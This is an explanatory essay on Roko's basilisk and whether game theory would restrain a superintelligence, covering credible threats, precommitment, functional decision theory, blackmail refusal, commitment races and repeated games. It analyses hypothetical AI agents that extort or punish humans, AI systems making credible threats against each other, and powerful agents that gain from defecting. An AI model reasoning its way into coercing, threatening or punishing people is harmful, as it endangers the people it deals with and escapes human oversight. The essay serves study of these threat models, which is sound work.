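# Whether game theory would restrain a superintelligent agent such as Roko's basilisk

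## Roko's basilisk and what it means for game theory to constrain an agent

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligence, an agent far more capable than humans at nearly every task, that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko proposed it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance because, by Roko's reasoning, merely learning of the argument made a person a more likely target. Most people meet the idea as a horror story, but it also raises two questions in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. The first is whether such an agent would have any reason to carry out the punishment, and the second is whether a different kind of superintelligence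 would have any reason to behave better.

### What Roko argued

Roko imagined a superintelligence meant to be benevolent, of the kind proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site. It would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means human goals, pursued in a way that leaves room for moral progress. It would prefer to have been built as early as possible, since it could have saved people who die every day. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of Yudkowsky's circle, puts the figure at more than 150,000 a day. The agent cannot change the past, but if people in 2010 could foresee that it would punish those who held back, they might give more money and so bring it into existence sooner.

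Roko wrote that the agent might therefore "have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) and who gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought that people who had considered this argument were especially exposed, because they had a better chance of simulating the agent's reasoning in their heads. He granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

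Roko argued that nobody should build the agent, because it would torture people who donated too little. Later retellings often present his argument as a pitch for donations, a mistake that Rob Bensinger (2015) corrects in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When one commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to turn a mob against Yudkowsky's research institute than to raise money for it, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the designers to replace the agent's proposed goal with one under which it could not use negative incentives on people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

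Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for about five years, saying that some repaired version of the idea might harm people who thought about it. Other users had mostly rejected the argument, but the ban drew attention to it and led many outsiders to believe that the site's members took it seriously.

The episode raises two questions. The first is whether the agent would carry out its threat. Commenters in 2010 thought it would not, because by the time it existed, the punishment would use up resources without changing the past. The second, broader question is whether a superintelligence would spare humans or cooperate with them at all.

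The wider question of whether game theory would restrain a superintelligent agent hardly arises for Roko's agent. It has broadly human values and wants people to flourish, so only the punishment needs explaining. People usually ask the wider question about an indifferent agent, one that gives human welfare no weight, positive or negative. If humans occupy land or use energy that such an agent could put to its own purposes, it is restraint that needs a special explanation, not harm. The timing also differs, because Roko's agent would be responding to choices that people had already made, whereas an indifferent agent would be dealing with people who could still react to it. Someone can consistently hold that incentives would fail to make Roko's agent cruel but would succeed in making an indifferent agent careful, or the reverse.

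### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, what each knows when moving, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason". They call a player rational if he always picks the action that leads to the outcome he most prefers, given what he expects the others to do.

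The most studied game of all is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, devised it around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to testify against each other. Each player can cooperate (in the story, stay silent) or defect (testify). With the figures that LessWrong's wiki uses in its article on the basilisk, the payoffs are these, the row player's first:

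| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **Defect** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 15 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better whatever the column player does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have got 10 if both had cooperated.

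Steven Kuhn observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) that this reasoning requires each player to know only his own payoffs. Neither has to know that the other is rational, or even what the other wants.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 10 to 15 by defecting. The equilibrium concept is more useful in the many games that have no dominant strategy and several equilibria, though it may not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

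Suppose now that the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. Backward induction solves games of this kind by finding the best choice at the last move, taking it as given, and working back to the beginning. The second player defects either way, because defecting gets him 15 rather than 10 if the first player cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the first player defected. The first player can work this out in advance, so he expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and he defects too. The commenters who doubted Roko's threat reasoned in the same way, starting with the agent's decision to punish because it comes last.

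Payoffs in game theory already include whatever sympathy or malice a player feels. If the numbers were dollars instead, and each player cared about the other's dollars exactly as much as his own, each would value mutual cooperation at 20, a single defection by either side at 15, and mutual defection at 2. Cooperating would then be the dominant strategy, and the dilemma would disappear. But two unselfish donors can still face a prisoner's dilemma if one is devoted to curing malaria, the other to building schools, and the original numbers measure the good that each one's cause receives.

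Ordinary exchange can have the same structure. In an example from Kuhn, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's color better. Each must choose whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, so the swap they both want won't happen unless something in their situation makes handing over a cap worthwhile.

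### Agreements that bind and agreements that do not

Game theorists divide their subject according to whether players can make binding agreements, such as contracts. In non-cooperative game theory, they cannot. Players may talk beforehand and agree on a joint plan, but according to *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), they will follow it "only if doing so is rational for them". Two players of the prisoner's dilemma can promise each other to cooperate and sincerely see the point of doing so, but each still gets 15 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

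The name "non-cooperative game theory" misleads many readers. Turocy and von Stengel stress that cooperation "can, and often does, arise" in non-cooperative models when the players find it in their own interest. The task is to find out when that happens.

Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements hold, so it sets betrayal aside and studies how much power the parties have and how they will divide their joint gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who could sign an enforceable contract would certainly agree to cooperate, for a joint total of 20. If they could also transfer payoff to each other, they would have to agree on how to split that total. Without a contract each gets 1, so neither will accept less than that, but any split between 19 to 1 and 1 to 19 leaves both at least as well off as having no deal. Their bargaining strength determines where in that range they end up.

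The division is important for dealings with a superintelligence. Modeling them with cooperative theory assumes that something would make the agent keep its agreements, whether a court, a mechanism built into it, or some other force it could not escape. That is a large assumption, and even if it holds, a binding agreement could give humans the 1 and the agent the 19.

### What it takes to constrain an agent

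Here, constraining an agent means making an act worse for it, judged by its own goals, so that a rational agent avoids the act. A fine does this by changing the consequences of an act while leaving the person's options and desires the same. By contrast, a locked door removes an option, and a good upbringing changes what a person wants.

Suppose a third party takes 6 from anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 9 instead of 15, which is less than the 10 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector brings minus 5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, even though neither player cares more about the other than before. A penalty of 4 would be too small, because defecting against a cooperator would still bring 11. The penalty has to exceed 5, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.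 If the third party catches only half of all defections, and the players weigh payoffs by their probability, the penalty has to exceed 10.

Turocy and von Stengel describe a case in which nobody needs to impose a fine. An internet company can offer good or poor service to a customer who cannot write the quality into the contract. Poor service is cheaper to provide, so the company will provide it whether or not the customer signs. The customer foresees this and does not sign, and both lose a deal they would have liked. A clause that lets the customer leave if the service is bad changes the company's incentives. It no longer earns anything extra by cheating a customer who signs, and its best reply is to serve her well. As in most arrangements of this sort, the old outcome, with poor service and no contract, is still an equilibrium too. The clause makes the good outcome stable once the two have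 reached it, but does not guarantee that they will.

Game theory does not oblige a player to cooperate. A game theorist works out which acts serve an agent's goals, given the moves open to it and to others, and the best act may well be betrayal, as in the original table. *Part I. Introduction*, the opening of a University of Wisconsin online textbook, notes that assuming a player is rational generally "rules out very few actions". The conclusions come mostly from the payoffs and from what each player expects the others to do.

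An agent's goals need not resemble human ones for incentives to work on it. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, explains that a self-interested agent need not wish others harm or care only about itself. It has its own description of the states of the world it likes, and it acts on that description. An agent that wanted only to compute more digits of pi would fit the definition. It would be indifferent to shame and imprisonment, but it would avoid losing half its computers for the same reason that a shopkeeper avoids losing half his customers. The theory would cover even an agent that enjoyed human suffering. Such an agent would benefit from the harm itself, so deterring it would take a larger loss.

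A penalty can constrain an agent only if it falls on something the agent values. People who want to constrain an alien mind therefore have to know at least a little about its goals, or else threaten something it would need for almost any goal, such as energy or hardware.

In one respect, game theory fits a superintelligence better than it fits people. The Wisconsin textbook describes the players of traditional game theory as acting as if they had consistent preferences and unlimited computational capacity, which is a poor description of human beings. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, the pair did not defect every time, as the equilibrium required. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that people could not be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. A superintelligence could do this more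 easily, and so would be closer to the theory's ideal player than any human is. That may not be good for humans, who sometimes cooperate because they haven't worked through the calculation.

Greater power, however, changes the payoffs in the table. If one player becomes so strong that betraying a cooperator brings it 40 instead of 15, the fine of 6 still leaves it with 34, against 10 for cooperating, so it defects. The penalty would now have to exceed 30 to deter it. The stronger player might also learn to escape the fine, or stop needing the other's help, so that mutual cooperation was worth 2 to it instead of 10. In each case, the same analysis that earlier led to cooperation now leads to defection. An argument that a superintelligence could easily ignore humans is therefore an argument about the payoffs, and it can be correct without game theory being wrong. For the same reason, an agent's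 rationality is not enough to show that it will behave well.

### Being spared, being no worse off, being treated well

People who ask whether game theory would protect humans from a superintelligence often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The least demanding is that the agent does not destroy humans. A better one is that it leaves them no worse off than if it had never existed. The best is that it treats them well, either by giving them a generous share of what it can produce or by attending to their welfare for its own sake.

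An argument that game theory would restrain the agent in one way may not show that it would restrain the agent in another. Suppose someone shows that the agent would lose more than it gained by wiping out humanity. That gives it a reason to leave people alive, but it could still take most of what they own. Even if humans willingly accepted the agent's terms, that would show only that they were better off with the deal than without it, and they could be very badly off without it. A man who hands his wallet to a robber prefers doing so to being shot, but he is still poorer than if he had never met the robber.

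The answer can also differ from person to person. In Roko's post, which RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* preserves, the agent's arrival might mean "a world of fun and plenty" for everybody who had ignored existential risk, and a "living hell" for a large part of those who had worked to reduce it, perhaps the less generous half. That agent does not destroy humanity and treats most people very well, but some of those who had tried to help end up far worse off than if nobody had built it.

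## Whether the agent would carry out its threat

A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. The Monkey Cage's *Thomas Schelling has died* (2016), about the economist who made the problem famous, explains that many threats fail this test. Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, so once the other person has done the forbidden thing, the punisher may decide not to bother. A farsighted opponent expects this and ignores the threat. Roko's basilisk faces an extreme form of this problem, because by the time it exists, people will already have decided whether to help create it.

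### Solving the game backwards

Suppose that a person who has heard of the agent decides whether to help create it. The agent later comes into existence, sees what she did, and decides whether to punish her if she refused. Helping costs her 10, and punishment would cost her 100. The agent gains 50 from her help, because it exists sooner, and punishing her would use up resources worth 1. The table shows the payoffs for each pair of plans, the person's first:

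| | Agent punishes refusers | Agent punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Person helps** | −10, 50 | −10, 50 |
| **Person refuses** | −100, −1 | 0, 0 |

Backward induction starts with the agent's choice. If the person has refused, the agent gets −1 by punishing her and 0 by leaving her alone, so it leaves her alone. She can work this out in advance, so she refuses, and both end up with 0. A worse punishment wouldn't change this, because even if she stood to lose a million instead of 100, the agent would still be comparing −1 with 0. Roko's original agent, which wants people to flourish, would have even less reason to punish her, since her suffering would also lower its own payoff.

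The table contains another Nash equilibrium, in which the person helps and the agent plans to punish refusers. She would lose by switching to refusal, and the agent would gain nothing by changing its plan, because it doesn't have to punish her if she helps. Game theorists normally discard this kind of equilibrium, since it depends on a threat that the agent would drop if she refused. Most serious argument about Roko's basilisk concerns whether anything could make that threat credible.

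The agent might punish past refusers to influence people who had yet to act, much as a court jails a thief partly to deter other thieves. Suppose the agent needs a living person to build hardware for it and values her obedience at 20, while punishing an earlier refuser would use resources it values at 1. The punishment would be worthwhile if it made the living person more than 5 percentage points likelier to obey. But nobody can fail to help create an agent that already exists, so the offence cannot recur. The agent could instead threaten living people directly over whatever it now wanted from them, and make an example of somebody who had disobeyed an actual order. Punishing past refusers is more plausible if the agent still needs people to build copies or successors of it, since they could refuse in much the same way. That reason for punishment disappears once the agent no longer needs human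 labor.

### When a policy of punishing would pay

The table assumes that the agent exists, but whether it does might depend on people's help. Suppose the agent values existing at 1,000 and has a 20 percent chance of existing if it is not the kind that punishes. Its expected payoff is then 200. Suppose instead that people can tell in advance that it would punish refusers, and that the help they give out of fear raises its chance of existing to 21 percent. Punishing everyone who still refused would lower its payoff by 10, to 990. Its expected payoff is then 21 percent of 990, or 207.9, so it does better as a punisher.

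If fear raised its chance of existing only to 20.1 percent, the agent would expect about 199 and do slightly worse. The policy breaks even at a rise of just over 0.2 percentage points. If punishing reduced its payoff by 1 instead of 10, a rise of about 0.02 points would be enough. Fear could also lower the agent's chance of existing, if enough people agreed with Roko that nobody should build such an agent.

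Even if a policy of carrying out the threat benefits the agent overall, the agent has a reason to abandon it at the last moment. Once the agent exists, it gets 1,000 if it drops the threat and 990 if it carries it out, and its choice can no longer affect whether it comes into existence. To benefit from the policy, the agent would need some way to commit itself beforehand, and people would need to know about that commitment while they were still deciding whether to help create the agent.

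### Binding oneself to punish

Game theorists call this commitment, which means fixing one's later act in advance so that one can no longer choose otherwise. Schelling, who recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that the idea came to him in graduate school, wrote in his best-known book that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy must expect a fight. If the agent in the table could remove its option of sparing refusers, and the person saw it do so, she would have to choose between −10 for helping and −100 for refusing, so she would help.

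Giving up one's own options deters an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. An army that burns the bridge behind it to rule out retreat, for example, won't deter an enemy who doesn't know the bridge is gone. Indiana University's *Thomas Schelling* reproduces the announcement of Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize, which credited him with showing that a party can gain by "overtly worsening its own options".

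Software may be able to commit itself to a course of action more firmly than people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a mechanism for holding AI agents to cooperative promises could also help them extort others by making their threats credible. It adds that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene.

Could an agent commit itself to punishing simply by deciding to, without removing its option to back out? The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a well-known puzzle about this. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You may then decide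 not to drink.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you will receive a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would gladly drink it if you had to do so to get the money. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Because you know this at midnight, it is very hard to intend to drink. The contract rules out hypnosis and side bets that would give you a new reason to do it. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since intentions depend on reasons for acting. The agent has the same problem with punishment. It might have an excellent reason to be an agent that intends to punish but still have no reason to carry out the punishment.

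Kavka had encountered the problem earlier in nuclear deterrence. A country may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation only adds useless harm. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis (1984) described the paradox that it may be right to form such an intention but wrong to fulfill it. The philosopher David Gauthier had tried to avoid the paradox by arguing that if it was rational to form the intention, it was rational to carry it out.

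Ten years later, Gauthier (1994) largely took this back. *Assure and Threaten* proposed that people should honor a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. Promises often meet this condition. If I promise to help with your harvest so that you will help with mine, and you do, I am still better off after keeping my word. But a threat that has failed normally doesn't meet it. Suppose I threaten to stop maintaining our shared lane if you stop helping with it, and you stop anyway. I would rather maintain the lane alone than let it fall apart, so carrying out the threat leaves me worse off than if I had never made it.

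Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a profitable policy. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose money on one occasion but can still gain from the policy overall. He ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, whose execution would harm the threatener more than the policy could ever benefit it.

Roko's basilisk could pass Gauthier's test if the numbers were right. If fear raises its chance of existing from 20 to 21 percent, then one in every 21 cases in which it exists is due to its policy. Without the policy, it could have expected an average of only about 952 across those 21 cases, whereas it has 990 after punishing. Unlike in nuclear retaliation, the agent loses little by punishing compared with what it gained from the policy.

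The agent has no opportunity to adopt the policy. Gauthier's firm exists before its competitors decide whether to cut prices, and it can let them know what it will do. Roko's basilisk does not exist while people are deciding whether to help, so it cannot remove its own options or form an intention then. Roko did not identify a time when it could have precommitted. Human builders could program it to punish, but the threat would then be theirs, and once they had the help they wanted, they would have no more reason than the agent to carry it out.

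Committing itself to the threat later would not help the agent either, at least if it considers only what its acts cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show why with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has obtained a rich AI system's original source code and will decide whether to blackmail the system by predicting how that original would behave. The system can rewrite itself before he decides, but this would not alter the copy he is studying. A system that considers only causal effects therefore sees no benefit in rewriting itself to resist. By the same reasoning, once the agent exists, committing itself to punish people could not change what they had believed about it years before.

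### Logical decision theories

All this assumes causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Roko was writing for readers who knew of rival theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the updateless decision theory developed by Wei Dai, a cryptographer. The best-known later version is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under these theories, known as logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

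Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. They choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A causal reasoner defects, since her choice doesn't affect her twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. A functional reasoner recognizes that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

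In Newcomb's problem, a woman can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before she chooses, a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that she will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change what is already in them. A functional reasoner treats her decision as settling what an accurate model of her would have shown. She expects $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes only the opaque box. She does not believe that her choice changes the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without influencing each other.

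An agent that follows functional decision theory does not need to commit itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional reasoners "always act as they would have precommitted to act". The basilisk's inability to adopt a policy before it existed therefore no longer seems to be an obstacle.

In a standard example, two programs, Alice and Bob, know each other's source code. Alice runs first and decides whether to leave Bob a large sum of money. Bob runs after she has decided, and can do things she would like or things she would hate. If Bob is a causal reasoner, Alice can see from his code that he will not waste resources punishing her, so she keeps her money.

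Suppose instead that Bob follows a logical decision theory. When Alice works out what Bob will do, she is in effect running his decision procedure. She will pay if it outputs "punish Alice unless she paid" and keep her money if it outputs "never punish". In the earlier table, Bob gets 50 from the first output and 0 from the second, so his procedure outputs the first. Alice pays, and Bob never has to punish anyone. Roko's argument puts a human in Alice's place and a superintelligence in Bob's.

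### What a person would have to know

In a 2014 discussion on Reddit, Yudkowsky accepted that the obvious objection, that punishment would waste resources, relies on causal decision theory. He thought the basilisk failed anyway, because being in Alice's position requires knowledge that no human has. Even two agents trying to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would need to know a great deal about each other to be sure that neither would cheat. He wrote that nobody on Earth could set themselves up to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

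A person who worries about the basilisk has only a description of it, perhaps a few sentences from a blog post, and not the agent's decision procedure. If the real agent would decide against punishing, Alice's calculation would come out differently, but this person's description and fear would stay the same. The agent therefore gains nothing from being an agent that punishes. If its chance of existing is 20 percent either way, punishing those who refused lowers its expected payoff from 200 to 198.

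Believers in the threat reply that a rough model of the agent might be enough. Newcomb's problem gives them some support, because with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But even a predictor that barely passes this threshold must be slightly more likely to predict one box for people who will take one than for people who will take both. A frightened reader may guess correctly that the agent would punish. If she would have made the same guess about an agent that would not punish, her guess is right by luck and does not depend on the agent's decision.

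The reply is harder to dismiss if punishment takes almost no resources. In the earlier example, the agent gained a percentage point when people's expectations tracked its policy perfectly, and it needed about a fifth of that gain to break even. A superintelligence might be able to punish people with so few resources that a millionth of the gain would be enough. One would still need some reason, other than the ease of punishment, to think that people's expectations tracked its policy even that much and that the resulting fear won it more help than opposition.

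Yudkowsky also pointed out that a blackmailing agent would do best if people believed its threat but it never carried the threat out. In the example, help from frightened people gives the agent a 21 percent chance of gaining 1,000, for an expected value of 210, compared with 207.9 if it follows through. Bob could not bluff successfully, because Alice has read his code and would know. A basilisk has no reason to be sincere unless the person it threatens can tell whether it is bluffing, so by studying it closely enough to tell, she would create the incentive she feared.

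She would also need to know what the agent wanted. One superintelligence might punish people for failing to help create it, while a rival might punish them for helping. Those who take the threat seriously answer that the two dangers need not cancel exactly, because the familiar version is simpler and more people have thought of it. Exact cancellation would indeed be a coincidence. Suppose the first agent has a 1 percent chance of existing and punishing, and the rival 0.8 percent. If the punishment is a loss of 100 and helping is itself a loss of 10, helping reduces the expected loss from punishment by only 0.2, so it isn't worthwhile. If the punishment is a loss of a million, the same small difference in probability means that helping reduces the expected loss by 2,000, so it looks compulsory.

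The objection therefore works poorly against someone who is sure that the odds lean one way, but it works better as a reason to question that certainty. The number of people who have imagined an agent is weak evidence about which agent anybody will build or what that agent would do. Without evidence about the actual agents, a person cannot tell whether helping would raise or lower her risk.

### Refusing blackmail

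In his first, much angrier reply in 2010, Yudkowsky told Roko that thinking in sufficient detail about a blackmailing superintelligence was the only thing that could give it a motive to follow through. He also said there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept beneficial trades with distant agents and ignore all their blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. On this view, even Alice need not give in, because Bob has no reason to threaten her if his procedure would find that she refuses whatever he threatens.

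Yudkowsky and Soares later worked through a similar case they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program herself. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects him to pay. A causal reasoner who receives the demand pays, because he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. He receives the demand because the blackmailer foresees that he will pay.

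A functional reasoner refuses to pay, because someone who pays loses $1,000 and someone who refuses never hears from the blackmailer. If the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs an average of $900, which is still less than $1,000. She therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, she would pay.

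Refusing to give in to threats works best against a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people. A superintelligence that could work out from old records how people would have responded to a threat would know who would never have given in. Punishing those people would use resources and could never have gained it anything.

Even so, the example depends on a blackmailer who adjusts her behavior to her victim's policy. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that people often take this for granted. Making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones protects you if the other party chooses its policy in response to yours. But to avoid exploitation, you refuse to let its demands influence your policy, and it may refuse to let your policy influence its demands for the same reason.

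### Who commits first

In the table at the start, the agent does best to punish nobody if the person is committed to refusing, and the person does best to help if the agent is committed to punishing refusers. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. If both commit without knowing the other's plan, she refuses and it punishes her, which is the worst outcome in the table, with a loss of 100 for her and 1 for the agent.

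In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo writes that an agent that can seriously hurt another can extract concessions by credibly threatening it, unless the victim has already credibly committed not to give in. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

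Which party commits "first" in these races depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on which acts earlier in time. An agent in the distant future could in principle commit first against somebody alive today, if she learned of its commitment before making her decision. For the same reason, she has little to fear from a commitment she cannot discover, and reading that some agent might make a threat is different from learning that it has made one.

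If people could read the agent's policy, though, one person's refusal might not protect her. An agent that punishes all refusers without checking who could have been frightened gains 50 from each person who gives in and loses 1 on each who does not. The policy benefits the agent if more than one person in 51 gives in because of it. Sparing firm refusers would avoid the wasted punishments, but then everybody who could read the policy would have a reason to become a firm refuser. The agent might therefore prefer to ignore how firm people were. As DiGiovanni objects, logical decision theories do not remove the incentive to keep one's own plan independent of the other side's. If both sides ignore whatever would weaken their bargaining position, they are back in a game of Chicken.

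Whether a threat succeeds can also depend on when a third party commits. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), one player threatens another, and a third player can defeat the threat by committing early to an offer of help. If the third player commits last, the victim cannot count on that help and gives in, even though the players and their goals are the same.

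Some people expect a superintelligence to solve the problem of commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a civilization should lock itself into resisting threats before it simulates any agent that might make them. Because the commitment would already be in place, such an agent would gain nothing by going ahead with a threat. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post makes the weaker claim that the method might stop a conflict from turning into a disaster if the two sides' commitments are only slightly incompatible.

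Refusing blackmail is a good strategy for people facing Roko's basilisk, even though it would not win against every possible agent. People can decide to refuse without knowing anything about the agent, and it can exploit them only if they learn its policy and give in. The commitment races that worry Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni are mainly between advanced AI systems that might be able to inspect each other's code.

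### Objections to functional decision theory

Roko's argument also needs the agent to follow something like a logical decision theory, and many philosophers think such theories are wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz explains why, as a referee for a philosophy journal, he was unconvinced by the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's version, functional decision theory. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never face blackmail again. Someone who follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

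Another of Schwarz's examples resembles the basilisk more closely. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory had recommended against having children, he might not exist, and he values his existence. So the theory tells him to have children and be miserable. Roko's basilisk would reason the same way if it spent resources punishing people because an agent that did not might never have existed. Schwarz considers such advice a defect in the theory, since the man exists whatever he does now.

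Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly on the grounds that its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem and escape blackmailers. Schwarz answers that whether its followers do better depends on which outcomes are compared. Among people who have received a blackmail demand, those who pay do better. Over a whole lifetime, those who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands, but someone could equally set out to reward followers of causal decision theory and punish followers of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair, arguing that in a fair problem the outcome depends on what the agent does, whatever theory led it to do so. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness.

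Functional reasoning also has a technical gap. A functional reasoner has to ask what the world would be like if her decision procedure gave a different output from its actual one. Since the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, she is supposing something mathematically impossible, like 7 being an even number. Schwarz notes that there is no good account of how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares list a related question among their open problems. The answer seems clear enough for Alice and Bob, who hold exact copies of each other's code, but nobody knows how to do the calculation for a superintelligence and a person who has read a blog post about it.

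A superintelligence would not necessarily adopt a logical decision theory. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, sees no clear pressure favoring agents that do. Causal reasoners can commit in advance to resist exploitation, or to cooperate with any program whose code matches their own. A causal reasoner that rewrote itself in this way would be preparing for future predictions. By its own standards, it would gain nothing from carrying out threats that people had imagined before it existed.

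Schwarz mentions that giving an agent a vengeful streak can also make it refuse blackmail. Someone who would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit will refuse on ordinary causal grounds. The same change would make the basilisk's threat credible. If the agent's enjoyment of punishing refusers outweighed the 1 it loses by doing so, it would punish them, and backward induction would predict this. That agent would be dangerous because of its goals, and it would punish people whether or not the threat had ever benefited it. Somebody would have to give it those goals, deliberately or by accident.

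Apart from that case, more intelligence doesn't make the agent's threat more effective. A more capable agent could judge more accurately who had thought about it and who might have given in, and it could punish them with fewer resources. But the threat has to influence people before the agent exists, so they must be able to predict the agent, however well it can predict them. The further its reasoning goes beyond theirs, the worse their predictions are likely to be. Its builders could get around this by publishing a simple rule of punishment that the agent could never alter. People would then have a definite punishment to fear, but they would also know who was threatening them while there was still time to stop the builders.

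## Repeated dealings and the fear of retaliation

Unlike Roko's basilisk, a superintelligence living alongside humans would deal with the same people repeatedly, and they could respond to what it had done before. Repetition can make cooperation rational even for players who care nothing about each other, so it is one of the main reasons to hope that an indifferent agent would behave well. That hope is only as strong as the agent's stake in continuing the dealings.

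### How repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose two players face the same prisoner's dilemma every year, with no known last year. As before, each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the other gets 0. One player follows a policy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and always defecting after that. The other player can therefore get 10 every year by cooperating, or 15 this year and 1 every year afterwards by defecting now.

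His choice depends on his discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year's payoff counts today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 to him now, and 10 the year after is worth 8.1. Cooperating gives him 10 a year forever, worth 10/(1 − δ), while defecting gives him 15 once and then 1 a year forever, worth 15 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least 5/14, or about 0.36. If he defects, he gains 5 once and loses 9 in every later year, so he would have to care very little about the future to do it.

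Unlike the basilisk's threat, hers is credible. Once both expect defection, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she has no reason to relent on her own. The two could still agree to return to cooperating, since both prefer 10 to 1, and if he expects her to agree, he has less reason to fear retaliation.

The argument fails if both players know which year is the last. Neither can retaliate after the final year, so both defect then, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier year too. A player who is unsure whether the dealings will continue can include the chance that they will in his discount factor. Even a perfectly patient player will defect if he sees only a 30 percent chance of another year, because 0.3 is below the 0.36 needed for cooperation.

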